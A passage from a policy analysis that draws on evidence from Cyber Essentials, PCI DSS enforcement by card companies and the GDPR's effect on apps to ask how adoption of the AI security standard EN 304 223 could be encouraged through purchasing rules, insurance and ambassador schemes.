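A private buyer can also get its suppliers to adopt a standard if they depend on it for business. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC says security incidents have fallen by about 80%, though it gives no comparison with similar firms that were not asked.

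However, most organisations that hold the certificate don't require their suppliers to have it. Pye Tait Consulting found that about 16% did, 33% were considering it and 51% were not. Officials and industry bodies interviewed for the evaluation said that small organisations may feel a much larger supplier would not take such a request seriously. The dental practice with a ChatGPT subscription is also a small customer of a much larger supplier.

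Some evidence suggests that Cyber Essentials makes firms more secure. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. This doesn't prove that the scheme works, though the speech presents it as proof, because organisations that choose to certify are probably more careful to begin with. In the evaluation, they rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never certified.

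### Payment cards: enforcement without a law

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that handles card data. The card companies wrote it and enforce it by contract. A shop needs an agreement with a bank to accept cards, and Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* makes that bank responsible for getting proof of compliance from the shop. Visa fines the bank, which can pass the fine on to the shop. Few shops can afford to refuse to comply, because they would have to stop taking cards.

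Even so, the contract alone did not get most large and mid-sized merchants to comply. Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program* reports that nearly 18 months after the rules took full effect, only 36% of the largest American merchants and 15% of mid-sized ones were complying. Visa was already issuing fines, which totaled $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to Finextra's *Visa introduces 20m acquirer incentive programme for PCI compliance*.

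In December 2006, Visa announced firm deadlines for the following year, with $20 million in incentives for banks. SC Media reports that once the deadlines had passed, banks faced monthly fines of $25,000 for each large merchant that did not comply and $5,000 for each mid-sized one. Compliance then rose very quickly, according to Visa's figures in eWeek:

| Date | Largest merchants (over 6 million Visa transactions a year) | Mid-sized merchants (1–6 million) |
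|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| October 2007 | 65% | 43% |
| End of 2007 | 77% | 62% |

Mid-sized merchants gained 47 percentage points in about a year. Device manufacturers took seven years to gain 31.

The fines were probably not the only reason retailers complied. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* says that Visa offered compliant retailers lower transaction fees because the threat of fines was working so poorly. Visa then relaxed the terms for retailers that were going to miss the deadline. In January 2007, the retailer TJX also disclosed one of the largest thefts of card data up to that time, which must have worried its competitors. Digital Transactions reports that 54% of smaller online merchants had complied by the end of 2007, although Visa had aimed its programme at the two groups of larger merchants.

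It also helped that Visa's programme covered only about 1,200 merchants, so the banks could follow up with each one. Those merchants handled around two thirds of Visa's transactions. Visa described compliance among the roughly six million smallest merchants only as "low", according to eWeek's *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*.

### Passing once and staying compliant

A merchant can pass its yearly assessment and then let its security slip. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, checks organisations some months before their final assessment, and nearly all of those it checked had passed an earlier one. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, the share that met every requirement at the interim check peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 14.3% in 2023.

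Full compliance was half as common in 2023 as in 2019, but the average organisation was missing 4.5% of the required controls, down from 7.7% in 2019.

The samples are also small. Verizon's percentages are consistent with totals of about 34 organisations in 2022, 11 of them fully compliant, and about 63 in 2023, nine of them fully compliant. Verizon suggests that many were busy preparing for a new version of the standard in 2023. The mix of organisations also changes. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes a rise in 2020 largely to more data from Asia-Pacific.

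The same arithmetic will affect EN 304 223 if anyone measures compliance with it. If a developer has a 95.5% chance of meeting each of the 49 mandatory provisions, and the chances are independent, it will meet about 47 of them on average but has only a 10% chance of meeting all 49 (0.955 to the power of 49). A survey that reported only full compliance would make such developers look far worse than they are.

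### A lighter assessment for small merchants

Card companies ask for less proof from small merchants. Under Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*, the main differences are:

| Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|
| More than 6 million | A full yearly assessment and report |
| 1–6 million | A yearly self-assessment questionnaire, which a qualified assessor has to validate in some cases |
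| Fewer than 1 million | A yearly questionnaire, but Mastercard itself does not require proof |

The smallest merchants still have to comply with PCI DSS. Mastercard leaves it to their banks to manage the risk, and checks that each bank has a programme for doing so.

Using a questionnaire instead of an audit would spare a small AI developer a future certification fee, but the developer would still have to do the threat modelling, testing and documentation. The estimate for the 12-person legal model firm included no outside assessment, so a questionnaire would not reduce it.

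### What compulsory rules can cost

The main argument against compulsion is that small firms may leave the market or never enter it. The best-known evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

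Those are large effects, and the fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become popular. But they are effects on apps rather than firms, and many of the apps that disappeared may have had hardly any users. Google's rules for the store also changed over these years. Because most apps are available both inside and outside Europe, it is hard to find a group that the law did not affect for comparison.

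The GDPR is also much broader than a security baseline like the PSTI Act, which has only three security duties. There is no sign of a similar collapse among device manufacturers. Between the 2024 and 2025 counts, Panesar and colleagues removed 35 manufacturers that had stopped selling connected devices or whose websites had disappeared, and added 68 new ones. Only 16 of the 68 had a disclosure policy. These counts are weak evidence that the law is harmless, because the sample is global and changes with the best-seller lists, and some of the newcomers may be ignoring the law.

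A purchasing requirement does less damage than a law, since a firm that can't meet it loses a contract but can sell to other customers. Meeting the requirement can still be a burden. Organisations interviewed for the Cyber Essentials evaluation complained most about the cost of the changes they had to make, and several said recertifying was getting harder each year. A large manufacturer told Ipsos that its machines rely on old software that would not comply.

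Compulsion can also lead firms to get certified without much interest in security. Some organisations in the evaluation described Cyber Essentials as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. That may be acceptable for a scheme with five technical controls that an assessor can check. It would be a bigger problem for EN 304 223, because much of the evidence is documents that the developer writes.

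### Which of these measures exist for AI

In late 2026, most of the measures that have worked elsewhere exist for software or IT in general but not for EN 304 223:

| Measure | Software and IT in general | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing rule | Cyber Essentials for some UK contracts | Optional model clauses in the EU and Australia, which do not name EN 304 223 |
| Certificate | Cyber Essentials, ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, but nothing for EN 304 223 |
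| Insurance | Free cover for small certified firms, and some insurers ask for Cyber Essentials | A few private schemes with their own standards |
| Ambassador scheme | For the UK's Software Security Code, since January 2026 | No equivalent for the UK AI code |

Purchasing has the best record of the four, and the government could start by using its own contracts. The Cyber Growth Action Plan, an independent analysis that the UK government commissioned, recommended in September 2025 using schemes such as Cyber Essentials to create "informed demand", so that buyers stop simply choosing the cheapest supplier. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026), in *UK Trends and Developments*, describe the plan and expect the UK's voluntary codes, including the one for AI, to become benchmarks for judging firms' security. Neither the plan's advice nor their prediction requires government departments to ask suppliers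 to follow the AI code.

A purchasing rule for AI would be harder to apply because EN 304 223 has no certificate. Cyber Essentials had one from the start, so an official with no security training could check whether a bidder held it. For AI, the government could begin with a few provisions that are easy to check, much as the PSTI Act began with three of 13 guidelines.

Insurance could reach many more firms than certification has. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, more than nine times the share with Cyber Essentials. Whether insurance encourages firms to certify depends on how insurers use the certificate. Organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of free cover when they certify. More than half of those surveyed for the evaluation had taken it, but almost none gave it as their main reason for certifying.

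Conditions on ordinary insurance may be more persuasive. One charity told Ipsos that cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the standard very useful but was considering Cyber Essentials Plus because insurers increasingly asked for it. Only a few interviews support this, but the second charity would be seeking certification purely because of the price of its insurance.

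In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it links to insurance. This link could motivate developers to adopt this private standard rather than ETSI's EN 304 223. Insurers that wanted to use EN 304 223 would need to know how much it reduces claims. Such figures are available for Cyber Essentials, though they are imperfect, because insurers can compare customers who hold the certificate with those who don't.

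Ambassador schemes mainly raise awareness. The UK government's *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* (2026) supports the voluntary code for software, not the one for AI. It launched on 15 January 2026, and a second group joined on 29 October. Members agree to promote the code, show how to apply it and give the government feedback. The first group included Cisco, Accenture, Palo Alto Networks and Lloyds Banking Group, according to ITPro's *UK government launches industry 'ambassadors' scheme to champion software security improvements*.

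The experience of Cyber Essentials suggests that publicity of this kind will not achieve much unless the ambassadors also require their suppliers to follow the code. At least one ambassador, the professional body for security specialists ISC2, told ITPro that it would require its partners to incorporate the code. If a bank like Lloyds required the same of its software suppliers, the effect could be much larger than that of talks and case studies.

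The last Breaches Survey measured recognition of the software code just before the scheme began, so comparing it with the next one will soon show whether the scheme has raised awareness. The government has no such baseline for the AI code.

Researchers could easily create a baseline for AI developers' adoption of EN 304 223. The standard requires developers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, just as the PSTI Act requires of device manufacturers. Researchers could count how many companies on a list of AI developers have the policy on their websites, and repeat the count every year. The count would cover only one of the standard's 49 mandatory provisions, but it would not depend on survey answers, and it could start before any law or purchasing rule changes developers' behaviour.
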